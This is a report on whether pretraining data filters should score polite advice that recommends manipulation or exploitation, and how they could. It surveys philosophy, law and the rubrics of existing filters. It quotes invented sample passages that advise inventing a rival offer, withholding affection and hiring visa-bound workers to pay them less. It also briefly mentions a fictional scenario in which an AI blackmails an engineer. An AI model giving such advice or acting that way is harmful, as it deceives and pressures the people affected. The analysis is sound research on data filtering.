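# Advice and business writing that recommends manipulation in polite language, and whether pretraining filters should score it

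## What this kind of writing is, and what a pretraining filter does

A language model is a program that learns to predict each next piece of text from what came before. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns from a corpus, a very large collection of documents taken mostly from the web. Before pretraining, developers run filters over the corpus to remove spam, duplicates and other material that they expect to make the model worse. Advice columns, sales guides and management articles pass through these filters. Most are harmless, but some recommend deceiving, pressuring or exploiting other people, and present this in polite prose as ordinary good sense. This report calls such advice normalized bad conduct. The question is whether filters meant to shape a model's values should score it, and how they could.

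Four short passages will make the subject concrete. All four are inventions, written to resemble common genres.

> **Passage A, a sales column.** When a buyer hesitates, give them a reason to act. Mention that another party has made an offer and that you would hate to see them miss out. There doesn't have to be another party. Most buyers have already decided, and you are helping them follow through.

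> **Passage B, a relationship column.** If he won't come round about the move, don't argue. Be a little cooler. Answer kindly but briefly, stop reaching for his hand, and let him notice. The warmth can come back once he has reconsidered.

> **Passage C, a management article.** Firms with high turnover should look at candidates whose visas tie them to one employer. Few hiring decisions offer a better return, because these candidates cannot easily leave, so they will accept a lower salary and tend to stay for years.

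> **Passage D, a consumer article.** Some agents try to hurry a hesitant buyer by saying another offer has come in when none has. Ask for confirmation in writing, and don't raise your bid the same day.

None of these examples contains a rude word. The advice in A, B and C harms someone other than the reader: the buyer, the partner and the worker, respectively. Here, "target" means the person harmed, and "reader" means whoever the text advises. Some of this conduct is illegal, but much of it is legal.

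### Depicting, discussing and endorsing

Passages A and D cover the same subject and give nearly the same information, so an unscrupulous agent could learn the trick from either. They differ in their attitude to the trick, and a scorer of normalized bad conduct would have to detect that difference.

A text can depict bad conduct without taking a position on it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story, partly written by a language model, that depicts a small betrayal without recommending it. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, and David, who secretly wants the job himself, gives her a lukewarm reference. Other texts discuss bad conduct by explaining it, studying it or warning against it, as passage D does. A text endorses conduct when it approves of it or recommends it, even without the word "should". Passage C could drop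 its first sentence and simply report that workers on restricted visas stay longer and cost less. Most readers would still take this as a recommendation if the article presented it purely as a benefit to the firm.

Philosophers of language make a related distinction between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when software fails to make this distinction. Counterspeech is text that answers hateful or false claims, and it usually has to repeat some of what it answers. In 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply, the reply repeated an average of 3.44 consecutive words from the statement. GPT-4, the most accurate of the three models tested on this task, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. Those models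 are now old, and prompts that taught the distinction reduced the errors even then. But the source of the confusion remains, because a warning shares vocabulary with what it warns against.

The distinction between use and mention doesn't always match the one between endorsement and discussion. Passage D quotes nobody, while a sales manual can quote a famous salesperson at length and approve of all of it. So a scorer could not rely on quotation marks or reporting verbs. It would have to infer what the writer of the whole text wants the reader to do.

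### Who bears the cost

Bad advice often harms the person who takes it, as when a column recommends a useless cure and its reader stays ill. But an agent who follows Passage A may well close the sale sooner, so the advice could be excellent if judged by whether it works for the person who asked.

*LifeTox* (2023), a dataset for training software to recognise harmful advice, contains a real case in which a tenant complains that the landlord keeps walking in without the 24 hours' notice that the lease requires. An adviser suggests balancing a cheap, fragile antique by the door so that the landlord breaks it, then crying until she is too embarrassed to return. The adviser adds that the tenant might get a month's free rent, and recommends claiming that the antique held a relative's ashes. The plan serves the tenant by deceiving the landlord. The target of such advice need not be innocent, since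 this landlord was breaking the lease.

The dataset contains 66,260 pieces of advice from a Reddit forum for ethical tips and 21,250 from a sister forum that accepts only unethical ones. Profanity is only slightly more common in the unethical tips (13.9%) than in the ethical ones (10.3%), which is good evidence that advice can be harmful without coarse language. The dataset matches passages A to C less closely than it appears to, because the second forum's name labels the tips as unethical. Its readers know the tips describe misconduct, often as a joke. Nothing in passage A indicates that anyone might object to the lie, and the word "normalized" refers to this missing signal.

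Text that teaches manipulation differs from text that manipulates its own reader. If an agent falsely writes in a property listing that there is already another offer, the listing deceives its reader. Passage A teaches agents to deceive, but may be candid with them. A text can do both, as when an advertisement for a course in high-pressure selling falsely claims that three seats remain. But a program that looks for pressure on the reader (urgency, flattery, false scarcity) could miss passage A, in which a columnist speaks frankly to a colleague.

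Nobody seems to know how much of a typical corpus consists of such advice. The closest figures are for genres. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports automatic labels for English web data, with how-to text at 1.8%, opinion at 5.4%, and 23.6% receiving more than one label. These figures give a rough size for the genres one would search first, but most how-to pages presumably involve no one to manipulate, and manipulative advice can also appear under other labels.

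### Scoring and filtering a corpus

FineWeb, a corpus that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, is a useful example because its makers documented each step. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they started with 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. They extracted the readable text from each page, dropped pages from a blocklist of adult sites, kept pages that a language detector classified as English, and applied rules to remove repetitive text. That left about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion, and further rules on features such as punctuation and short lines reduced it to 15 trillion.

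Up to this point no step had asked what a page was worth to a learner. For that one needs a document scorer, a program that gives every document a number or label for some attribute. The attribute here was educational value, and the procedure ran as follows:

1. A large model, Llama 3 70B, graded 460,000 sample pages from 0 to 5.
2. The researchers trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce 410,000 of those grades, and held back the other 50,000 to check it.
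3. The classifier scored the entire corpus.
4. Pages with a score of 3 or more went into a new corpus, FineWeb-Edu, of 1.3 trillion tokens. The rest, over nine tenths of the text, stayed out.

Small models trained on FineWeb-Edu then answered 37% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 33% for models trained on unfiltered FineWeb. The classifier reached an F1 of 82% on the held-back pages. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged documents that belong in the category, with recall, the share of documents in the category that the classifier flags. Here the large model's ratings determined which pages counted as educational, so F1 measures how well the small classifier reproduces those ratings.

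Filters use a small classifier because labelling a whole corpus with a large language model is expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about 46 million dollars. Penedo and colleagues used their classifier to score a corpus more than ten times the size of FineWeb-Edu in 6,000 hours of processor time.

The filter also needs a threshold, and moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing another. The filter in *LittleLearner*, meant to keep only text suited to the first years of American schooling, let through almost nothing too advanced in tests but kept only 35–42% of the suitable documents. For a filter that removes manipulative advice, loosening a strict standard of proof would catch many more columns like passage A but also remove more warnings like passage D.

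A single score can also hide important properties of a document. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that a document may rate highly for educational value and still carry heavy commercial bias. Their small models therefore label each document on 18 properties, including commercial bias, content safety and depth of reasoning, and they have released over three billion such annotations. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) similarly applies 12 labels to each of 23.6 billion documents, so a developer can select a dataset with a simple database query. Adding another attribute to a system like this is an ordinary engineering task, but it would not guarantee that a small model could judge the attribute reliably.

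Scoring a long document in parts requires a rule for combining the scores. In a scoring run over 322 million documents, *Edu-QuRating* (2026) cut each text into chunks of 512 tokens, scored the chunks and averaged the results. Averaging suits educational value, which tends to be spread through a page. But if passage C sat in the middle of a long and otherwise decent article on recruitment, the decent parts would dilute its effect on the average.

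Filters can affect subjects that nobody meant to target. When Penedo and colleagues compared the topics in their two corpora, they found that the educational filter had reduced a cluster labelled "Business, Finance, Law", where passages A and C would probably fall. The filter reduced this cluster regardless of whether the business advice was honest.

### Filtering for knowledge and filtering for dispositions

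Some filters are meant to limit what a model knows. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic removed documents that a classifier scored as containing dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

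A filter of this sort succeeds when the model can't answer the question. A dispositional filter instead selects documents for their expected effect on a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. Passages A and D show how different the two aims are. A developer who wanted to keep a model ignorant of the invented rival offer would have to delete both passages, since both explain it. A developer who wanted the model to be less inclined to recommend the trick would delete A and keep D, and might well look for more passages like D. The resulting model should still know the trick thoroughly, since it could hardly warn a buyer otherwise.

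The tests also differ. A quiz measures knowledge, but to measure dispositions, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, describe a situation to the model and offer it an acceptable course of action and an unacceptable one that has some practical appeal. They use the term "alignment pretraining" for the study of how the choice of pretraining data shapes dispositions. They varied text about the behaviour of AI systems, which is quite different from advice to estate agents. At the end of their work on weapons, Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that removing documents that encourage deception or sabotage by AI systems might leave models "less inclined to engage in them in the first place".

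Such proposals go against the usual view of what each stage of training does. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes this view as holding that pretraining teaches a model facts and associations rather than values. The model learns values in post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes current practice in much the same way, but proposes putting the desired character into the pretraining data.

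Marks and colleagues offer an account of why pretraining might matter for conduct too. To predict a forum argument or a novel, a model has to represent the people in it, with their aims and habits. Pretraining thus gives the model a large cast of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The three researchers say they are unsure how complete this account is. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conjecture that where post-training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what its pretraining led it to expect. They had in mind an AI that blackmails an engineer in a fictional scenario, but one can ask whether the conjecture also applies to a model advising an estate agent.

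The hypothesis is that a model trained on a lot of text that approves of manipulation, deception or exploitation may come to treat such conduct as normal. The weaker version concerns the model's advice. If a user asked how to deal with a slow buyer, the model would suggest inventing a rival offer, unprompted, and fail to mention that this is a lie. The stronger version concerns the model's own conduct, such as making up a rival bidder when it negotiates on someone's behalf. Evidence for the weaker version would not establish the stronger one. No known experiment has varied only this kind of text in pretraining, so both versions rest for now on inference from experiments with other material.

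## Where persuasion and hard bargaining become wrongful

A scorer for normalized bad conduct needs a criterion of bad conduct. Philosophers and legislators have each proposed several, and the behaviour rules that AI developers publish for their own models amount to another. Nobody wrote these criteria for web pages, but we can still apply them to the sales column (passage A), the relationship column (B) and the management article (C) to see what each one catches.

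### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to drop her plan and follow his. He has run out of good arguments and doesn't want to use force. He might exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, or show that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she refuses. People call all of these tactics manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what they have in common, and most of their answers fall into three groups.

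On the first view, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising (as popularly imagined) but almost nothing that an advice column would recommend. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give a more useful version, defining manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits passage A well enough, since the buyer can see that the agent wants a quick sale but can't see that the other offer is fictional. It fits passage B poorly, because the whole plan there is to "let him notice". Whitfield's variant requires only that the manipulator's intentions be obscure and deniable. It fits B better, since someone who answers "kindly but briefly" can always insist that nothing is the matter. But a teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing, and most people would still count nagging as manipulative.

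The second family treats manipulation as trickery. In Noggle's 1996 version, beliefs, emotions and patterns of attention each have standards, and a manipulator tries to make the target's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Trickery theorists disagree about whether the standard should be the manipulator's own or an objective one, but Passage A is clearly trickery by either, because the agent knows the offer doesn't exist. Passage B is again a problem, because the partner ends up with an accurate belief, that warmth will return when he gives in.

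Pressure accounts deal with B directly. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient, neither convinced nor forced, takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. Kligman and Culver draw the line where the influencer stops trying to convince someone in good faith and starts using calculated pressure to get agreement. The relationship column crosses that line with its first piece of advice, "don't argue".

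One could join the accounts with an "or", as Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Critics object that this doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Others, such as Ackerman and Cohen, doubt that any set of conditions will capture the word. Scoring probably doesn't require settling this disagreement. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint often matters more than defining manipulation. Those features are easy to state for A and B, since one column recommends planting a false belief and the other recommends punishing someone for refusing.

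Showing that conduct is manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. If Tonya has hidden a bomb, few people would object to Irving, her interrogator, playing on her guilt. Many philosophers therefore hold that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. Others hold that there is only a presumption against it, which can lapse altogether, as with a feint in sport. Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because so much of it eases ordinary social life.

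Manipulation doesn't have to harm its target. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate, knowing that "10% fatality" would put the patient off, may be steering the patient towards the better choice, and people still disagree about whether this is manipulation. Plenty of influence also works on feelings without anyone objecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of dressing up for an interview and showing smokers graphic pictures of what smoking does. A scorer that treated every appeal to emotion as manipulation would flag much public health advice.

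### Exploitation in deals that help both sides

Passage C contains no lies or emotional pressure, and the candidates may be delighted with the job. If the article recommends anything wrong, it is exploitation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines as taking unfair advantage of someone.

Exploitation can leave its victim better off. In the usual example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The water saves his life, yet the seller seems to have wronged him. The natural explanation is that he did worse than he would have in a fair deal, but this requires an account of what makes a deal fair.

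Suppose an hour of someone's work is worth $10 to an employer, and the worker needs $2 an hour to subsist. The employer could pay $9 and still profit, but pays $3 because the worker has nowhere else to go. The employer keeps $7 of the $8 that the arrangement creates. The lopsided split alone doesn't explain the unfairness, because by that test the hiker exploited the man who sold him the water. If the hiker values his life at a million dollars, he gets 99.9% of the gains from that trade.

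So philosophers have looked for other standards, and these give different verdicts on passage C:

- For Sample and Snyder, a deal is unfair when it leaves the other party's basic needs unmet. An engineer on a restricted visa who earns less than her colleagues but lives comfortably would pass.
- Wertheimer compares the price with what a competitive market would produce, without undue pressure or gaps in information. Passage C fails, because the salary is low precisely where rival employers can't easily bid.
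- Steiner requires an earlier injustice that shifted the gains. The verdict then depends on whether the visa rule is itself unjust, which is a political question that no text classifier is going to resolve.
- Vrousalis drops fairness and looks for domination, where one party enriches itself by using its power over another. This seems to fit C.

Ferguson adds a condition about the exploiter's state of mind. The exploiter must gain unfairly and must believe, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs the other person. The phrase "ought to have believed" matters because a test that required actual belief would miss texts that treat bad conduct as ordinary. The writer of passage C, for example, gives no sign of thinking that anyone is wronged.

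A defender of passage C could plausibly argue that hiring these people cannot be morally worse than ignoring them, because the firm had no duty to hire them, they accepted freely and they are better off. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists of exploitation are sceptical of it, but it is still seriously debated, unlike any defence of inventing bidders.

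Locke thought that a merchant could charge the going rate for an anchor even when that rate was high, but that he would act unjustly if he charged the captain of a distressed ship 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100. Passage C resembles the second case because it recommends candidates on the grounds that they "cannot easily leave". An article that recommended the same candidates for their skills, at the same salary as everyone else, would be unobjectionable.

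### Business as a poker game

The best-known defence of hard dealing is Albert Carr's article "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", which the *Harvard Business Review* published in 1968. Carr observed that ordinary business practice violates private morality, that most business people accept this, and that anyone who refuses to do so competes at a disadvantage. He concluded that business has its own ethics. Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, sums up the thesis as the claim that these are the ethics of a game, specifically poker. Nobody calls a poker player a liar for betting high on a weak hand, because everyone at the table knows that players do this.

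Carr's analogy between business and poker is weaker than it looks. *Of Dice and Men* points out that Carr uses "game" and "poker" interchangeably, though only some games involve bluffing. Carson, in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), adds that poker players mostly bluff by betting and keeping a straight face, whereas business people bluff by making false statements.

The more damaging reply is that people outside a game generally don't know that bluffing is part of it. *The Moral Poker Face* makes this reply to a similar defence of everyday bluffing by László Mérő. A couple buying their first home may not know that agents bluff, and even if they do, they may never have agreed to it.

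Much of the later debate concerns the narrower practice of lying about the worst price one would accept. Carson imagines a seller who says that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest he will take for his house when he would take $80,000. He argues that this usually isn't a lie, because nobody in that setting takes the speaker to be guaranteeing the truth of the statement. He thinks it is permissible if the seller has good reason to believe that the buyer is doing the same, and usually wrong otherwise, which protects the unusually honest or naive buyer. Strudler, in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, rejects Carr's appeal to consent but defends such lies when the context is fair, arguing that negotiators assume the risk of hearing them. Sherwood (2025), in *An unreasonable assumption*, disputes that defence. Careful people disagree about this, so a scorer shouldn't treat the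 question as settled.

None of this justifies Passage A, because whether a rival offer exists is a matter of fact. Carson distinguishes false statements about what one would settle for from false statements about matters of fact, and cites evidence that negotiators commonly condone the first but not the second. American labour law draws a similar line. Under a doctrine dating from a 1956 Supreme Court case, the parties to wage talks must be honest in claims that someone could objectively verify, but statements about their own bargaining position are exempt.

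Used car salesmen once tried the trick on Carson. He and his wife needed a car within a week, and the salesmen could tell. One salesman crossed the showroom, spoke to a colleague and came back. The colleague then dialled a number, the first salesman's desk phone rang, and the couple heard him take a $3,500 bid from a "Mr. Smith".

Deception also harms other traders. In *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, Cramton and Dees (1993) describe buyers who expect sellers to overstate quality. These buyers discount every such claim and offer only what poor goods are worth, so an honest seller can't get a fair price for good ones. A sales column that teaches agents to invent bidders does similar harm to agents whose bidders are real.

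### Where the law draws the line

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. An agent who followed passage A would meet every part of this test for deception. The story is almost certainly material because its purpose is to make the buyer act.

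The same law allows puffery, exaggerated praise that no reasonable buyer takes as a statement of fact. An agent may call a flat the loveliest in the city, but if she says it has a new roof, that must be true.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's decisions. It has separate rules for misleading and aggressive practices, and an annex lists conduct that is unfair in all circumstances. One item on that list comes close to passage A. It prohibits falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time to get an immediate decision. The directive covers traders who deal with consumers. A firm that bluffs another firm, or a private seller who invents a bidder, is subject mainly to the general law on fraud and misrepresentation.

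Passage B falls under a different branch of law. In England and Wales, section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or close relative an offence. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous, and it must either make the victim fear violence on at least two occasions or cause serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. The offence also requires that the offender knew, or ought to have known, that the behaviour would have this effect. A week of coolness over a house move falls far short of that threshold, but the same tactic, used for years alongside threats and control of money, could form part of the offence.

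Whether the advice in passage C is legal depends on the country and the visa. In the United States, employers of workers on the main skilled-worker visa must pay at least the going wage, and preferring visa holders to citizens can count as unlawful discrimination. Elsewhere, a firm might follow the article without breaking any rule. A scorer that used illegality as its criterion would therefore catch A and miss B, and scoring C would require information about where the reader lives.

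### How polite wording makes misconduct acceptable

The psychologist Albert Bandura proposed an explanation for how decent people do harm without feeling bad about it. Most people have moral standards and mostly follow them to avoid self-reproach. They escape that reproach by describing what they do in a way their standards don't condemn. Bandura called this moral disengagement and identified eight mechanisms, including blaming the victim, playing down the consequences, and euphemistic labelling, which gives harmful conduct a harmless name.

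Passage A depends on polite language, in which the lie becomes "a reason to act" and telling it becomes "helping them follow through". In passage C, people who are unable to resign "tend to stay for years". Without these phrases, the advice is to tell the buyer about an offer that doesn't exist and to pay workers less by hiring people who can't quit, which few editors would print.

Experimental evidence suggests that a name alone can change what people do. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. The experimenters called it the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for the rest, and changed nothing else. In the first round, about a third cooperated under the first name and about two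 thirds under the second. Neither name disguised a wrong, so the result supports Bandura's claim about euphemism only indirectly. It also suggests that Carr's comparison may affect behavior as well as describe it, because telling people that they are playing a hard-nosed game may lead them to play it that way. An experiment on students can't show whether a language model picks up anything comparable from its training text.

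### Rules that developers write for their models

Some AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these are a possible source of a criterion. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited three of them: a specification from OpenAI with 46 statements, Anthropic's 2023 constitution with 49, and 23 rules that Google's researchers wrote for a chatbot called Sparrow. For each statement, the researchers generated 20 test prompts, collected the models' replies, and had either the same model or another one judge whether each reply complied. When a developer's own model both wrote and judged the replies, it rated 82% of them compliant for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse on the statement about political manipulation than it did on average. The models tested are now old.

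These rules are of limited use for judging documents because they govern what an assistant says to its users, and a rule about political manipulation hardly applies to cases involving a house buyer or a worker on a visa.

The audit is more useful as a warning about wording. One OpenAI statement on imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic safety advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. A carelessly worded criterion for bad advice would cause similar errors. For example, "Flag any text that recommends hiding information from the other party" would flag every article on salary negotiation that tells readers to keep their lowest acceptable figure to themselves. Carson knows of no serious argument that withholding this figure is wrong. Cramton and Dees count concealment as deception only when its purpose is to create or support a false belief, and a usable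 criterion would need that qualification.

### Clear wrong, disputed, acceptable

These standards don't combine into a single test, but they agree often enough to sort advice into three classes. Advice is a *clear wrong* if it works by deceiving the target about a fact that matters to the decision, or by deliberately making someone suffer for refusing, and nothing in the situation excuses it. It is *disputed* if informed people still argue about a worked-out defence of the conduct. It is *acceptable persuasion* if the target can recognise the influence for what it is and remains free to weigh or ignore it.

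| What the text recommends | Legal position | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a rival offer (A) | Unlawful for traders selling to consumers in the US and EU | Clear wrong |
| Withholding affection until a partner gives in (B) | Lawful in itself; may be part of an offence if repeated and serious in effect | Clear wrong |
| Recruiting people because their visas trap them, and paying them less (C) | Varies by country and visa | Disputed |
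| Naming a false "lowest price" | Usually lawful | Disputed |
| Quoting survival rates to steer a patient | Usually lawful | Disputed |
| Keeping one's lowest price private | Lawful | Acceptable persuasion |
| Calling a flat the loveliest in the city | Lawful as puffery | Acceptable persuasion |

B's placement is less certain than A's. The column recommends coolness as a tool and makes affection conditional on giving in, whereas a column that only observed that people cool towards each other after a quarrel would be harmless. C could reasonably move up a class. It stays in the middle because the non-worseness claim has serious defenders, and because the firm could be cleared under two of the four accounts of unfairness, depending on the salary and on whether the visa rule is just.

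The class depends on both the advice and its setting, so a small change in wording can change the class. A column that tells professional negotiators to overstate their lowest price is a disputed case. If it adds that the trick works best on couples buying their first home, who tend to believe what they hear, the advice becomes clearly wrongful, because Carson's defence does not cover deceiving such people.

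## What existing filters are told to look for

You can learn a good deal about a filter from its instructions and training examples before running it. For example, if a developer has a large model grade web pages for profanity and violence, then trains a small classifier to copy the grades, nothing in that training specifically teaches the classifier to detect a polite lie. AI companies mostly keep their filters' instructions and training examples private, but two research teams described theirs in detail in 2025. Both wanted to catch harm that cruder tools miss.

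### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

The crudest of those tools is the blocklist, which removes any page containing a listed word. C4, an early web corpus, was filtered this way using a public list of obscene words. Such a list would catch nothing in Passages A to C. Blocklists also remove pages worth keeping. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical article on preventing suicide, which a filter may reject because it contains the term "self-harm".

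A toxicity classifier uses more than single words, but what it labels toxic depends on its training examples. According to Mendu and colleagues, the widely used Perspective API was trained mostly on hate speech, sexual content and bias. Courteous advice to an estate agent doesn't resemble any of these.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) measured how many unsafe web pages such tools miss, treating grades from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as correct. The grades ran from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Of the pages graded 3 or higher, a profanity checker flagged 9%, and Llama Guard, which Meta built to screen conversations with chatbots, flagged 26%. Human raters might have graded the pages differently, but profanity evidently accounts for few of GPT-4o-mini's high grades.

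### The Safety Pretraining rubric

GPT-4o-mini followed a detailed rubric. Maini and colleagues then scored pages in bulk with two smaller models. Qwen 2.5-7B received the same rubric as a prompt, and an embedding classifier converted each page into a list of numbers and predicted a grade from them. Each page got the higher of the two scores. Another model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, adding warnings and context, and pages that scored 4 or 5 became material for teaching refusals. Models trained on the resulting data were more resistant to harmful requests.

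The rubric asks whether a page suits "public use, educational environments, or general audiences", which makes it more like a film rating than a judgement about conduct. In shortened form, the levels are:

- Level 0: respectful language, with no adult themes, violence or references to illegal activities.
- Level 1: mild profanity, mild romance, and passing references to alcohol or stressful topics.
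- Level 2: minor insults, brief mentions of politics or religion, and mild financial, legal or medical advice without professional endorsement or disclaimers.
- Level 3: stereotypes, sexual themes, moderate violence, and brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crimes.
- Level 4: slurs, extremism, detailed references to illegal activities, detailed financial, legal or medical advice that could lead to harm, and encouragement of self-harm, violence or "other dangerous actions".
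- Level 5: hate speech, threats, disclosure of personal information, and "promotion or instruction of illegal or harmful actions".

A page gets the highest level that applies. The wording of the levels permits a wide range of grades for passages A to D. The table below is based on applying the levels by hand, not on measurement, and the trained classifiers might grade the passages differently.

| Passage | Lowest plausible level | Highest plausible level | What the grade depends on |
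|---|---|---|---|
| A, invented rival offer | 0 | 5 | Whether the scorer recognises the lie as illegal or harmful |
| B, withheld affection | 1 | 5 | Whether coldness towards a partner is a "harmful action" |
| C, workers tied by visas | 0 | 5 | Whether harm to the workers counts |
| D, warning to buyers | 0 | 4 | Whether describing a dishonest practice is a reference to illegal activity |

The scores depend heavily on how a model interprets "harmful" at level 5, which the rubric doesn't define. The harms it names elsewhere include weapons, violence and self-harm, so a model would probably apply the word more readily to physical danger than to a week of short answers and no hand-holding. The word "illegal" should help with passage A, but the column doesn't mention consumer law, so the scorer would have to recognize on its own that it applies.

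The lines about advice mainly protect the reader. Level 2 penalises financial or legal advice that comes without a disclaimer, and passage C arguably qualifies. Adding "consult an employment lawyer before acting" would satisfy that line of the rubric but leave the workers no better off. Level 4 mentions advice that "could lead to harm" without specifying to whom, but because the sentence is about financial, legal and medical advice, most people would think first of a reader who loses money or takes the wrong dose.

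Passage D has the opposite problem, because a strict scorer could treat it as a brief mention of a crime, which is level 3, or even as a detailed reference to illegal activity, which is level 4. The rubric doesn't lower a page's level for condemning what it describes. Words of endorsement, such as "encouraging" and "promotion", appear only at levels 4 and 5, while the lower levels are based on mentions. So the warning could get a higher level than the sales column, particularly if the scorer took the column for ordinary business advice.

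The rubric includes one worked example, a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government, which gets a 4 for "illegal activity". That example is too blatant to help a model much with passage A. Some of the smaller models that Maini and colleagues tried applied the rubric erratically. One gave a regional climate forecast a 3 for "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity", and another gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity". Neither model ended up in the final filter, but their mistakes suggest that leaving "harmful" and "illegal" undefined can make a scorer unpredictable rather than consistently lenient.

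### Training examples and coarse language

The embedding classifier never sees the rubric. It learns from graded examples, and most pages in FineWeb are clean, so Maini and colleagues added more toxic text to give it enough to learn from. Their mixture contained:

- 3,000 posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, spread over 24 categories of unsafe or toxic content;
- 3,000 examples from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech;
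- 3,000 toxic comments from a dataset released by Jigsaw, a unit of Google;
- 30,000 pages from FineWeb, most of which served as safe examples.

A classifier will use any feature that separates its examples. Forum posts and abusive comments differ from ordinary web pages in content, but they also tend to be shorter, angrier and more vulgar. If nearly all the polite prose in the mixture is safe and much of the unsafe text is coarse, then coarse language predicts the grade quite well. The classifier could do well on examples like these without learning anything about deception, and it would then give passage A a low score because the passage reads like the safe pages.

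This is an inference from the mixture, and a few details count against it. ToxiGen focuses on implicit hate speech, much of which contains no slurs, so the classifier can't rely on vulgarity alone. Some FineWeb pages also had grades above 0, and the training procedure gave such examples extra weight. If GPT-4o-mini had marked polite but manipulative pages as unsafe, the classifier would have been trained on a few. The final score is also the higher of two scores, so Qwen could still flag a page that the embedding classifier missed. Scoring passage A beside a vulgar rewrite that gives the same advice would test the inference directly.

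The embedding classifier splits a long page into chunks and keeps the highest chunk score. This would suit this kind of text because averaging the scores would dilute a high one.

### HarmFormer and its five harms

The Safety Pretraining rubric does a poor job of distinguishing between endorsing something and discussing it. Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft built their scheme around that distinction. It sorts pages into three classes for each of five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. "Toxic" pages promote the harm or give instructions for it, "Topical" pages discuss it neutrally or critically, and "Safe" pages have nothing to do with it. Under illegal activities, for example, a detailed guide to financial fraud is Toxic and an article on cybersecurity awareness is Topical. A filter built on this scheme can delete the first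 and keep the second, as a developer would want to do with passages A and D.

The five harms cover these passages poorly. Passage A might count as a guide to financial fraud, although inventing a rival offer has little in common with the darknet markets in the same definition. Passages B and C fit none of the five, so they would be classed as Safe, along with harmless text such as recipes.

To apply the scheme, the team wrote a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o and used the resulting labels to train HarmFormer, a 149-million-parameter model that takes up to 1,024 tokens of a page as input. They tested the prompt on 491 web pages, which two in-house experts had each labelled independently with fairly good agreement (0.77, where 1 is perfect). On the Toxic class, the prompt reached an F1 of 0.83, against 0.63 for Perspective API. Perspective's precision was nearly as high (0.80 against 0.87), but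 it found only 51% of the toxic pages, compared with 79% for the prompt. The team developed the prompt partly by improving its results on these same pages, so 0.83 may somewhat overstate its performance on other pages.

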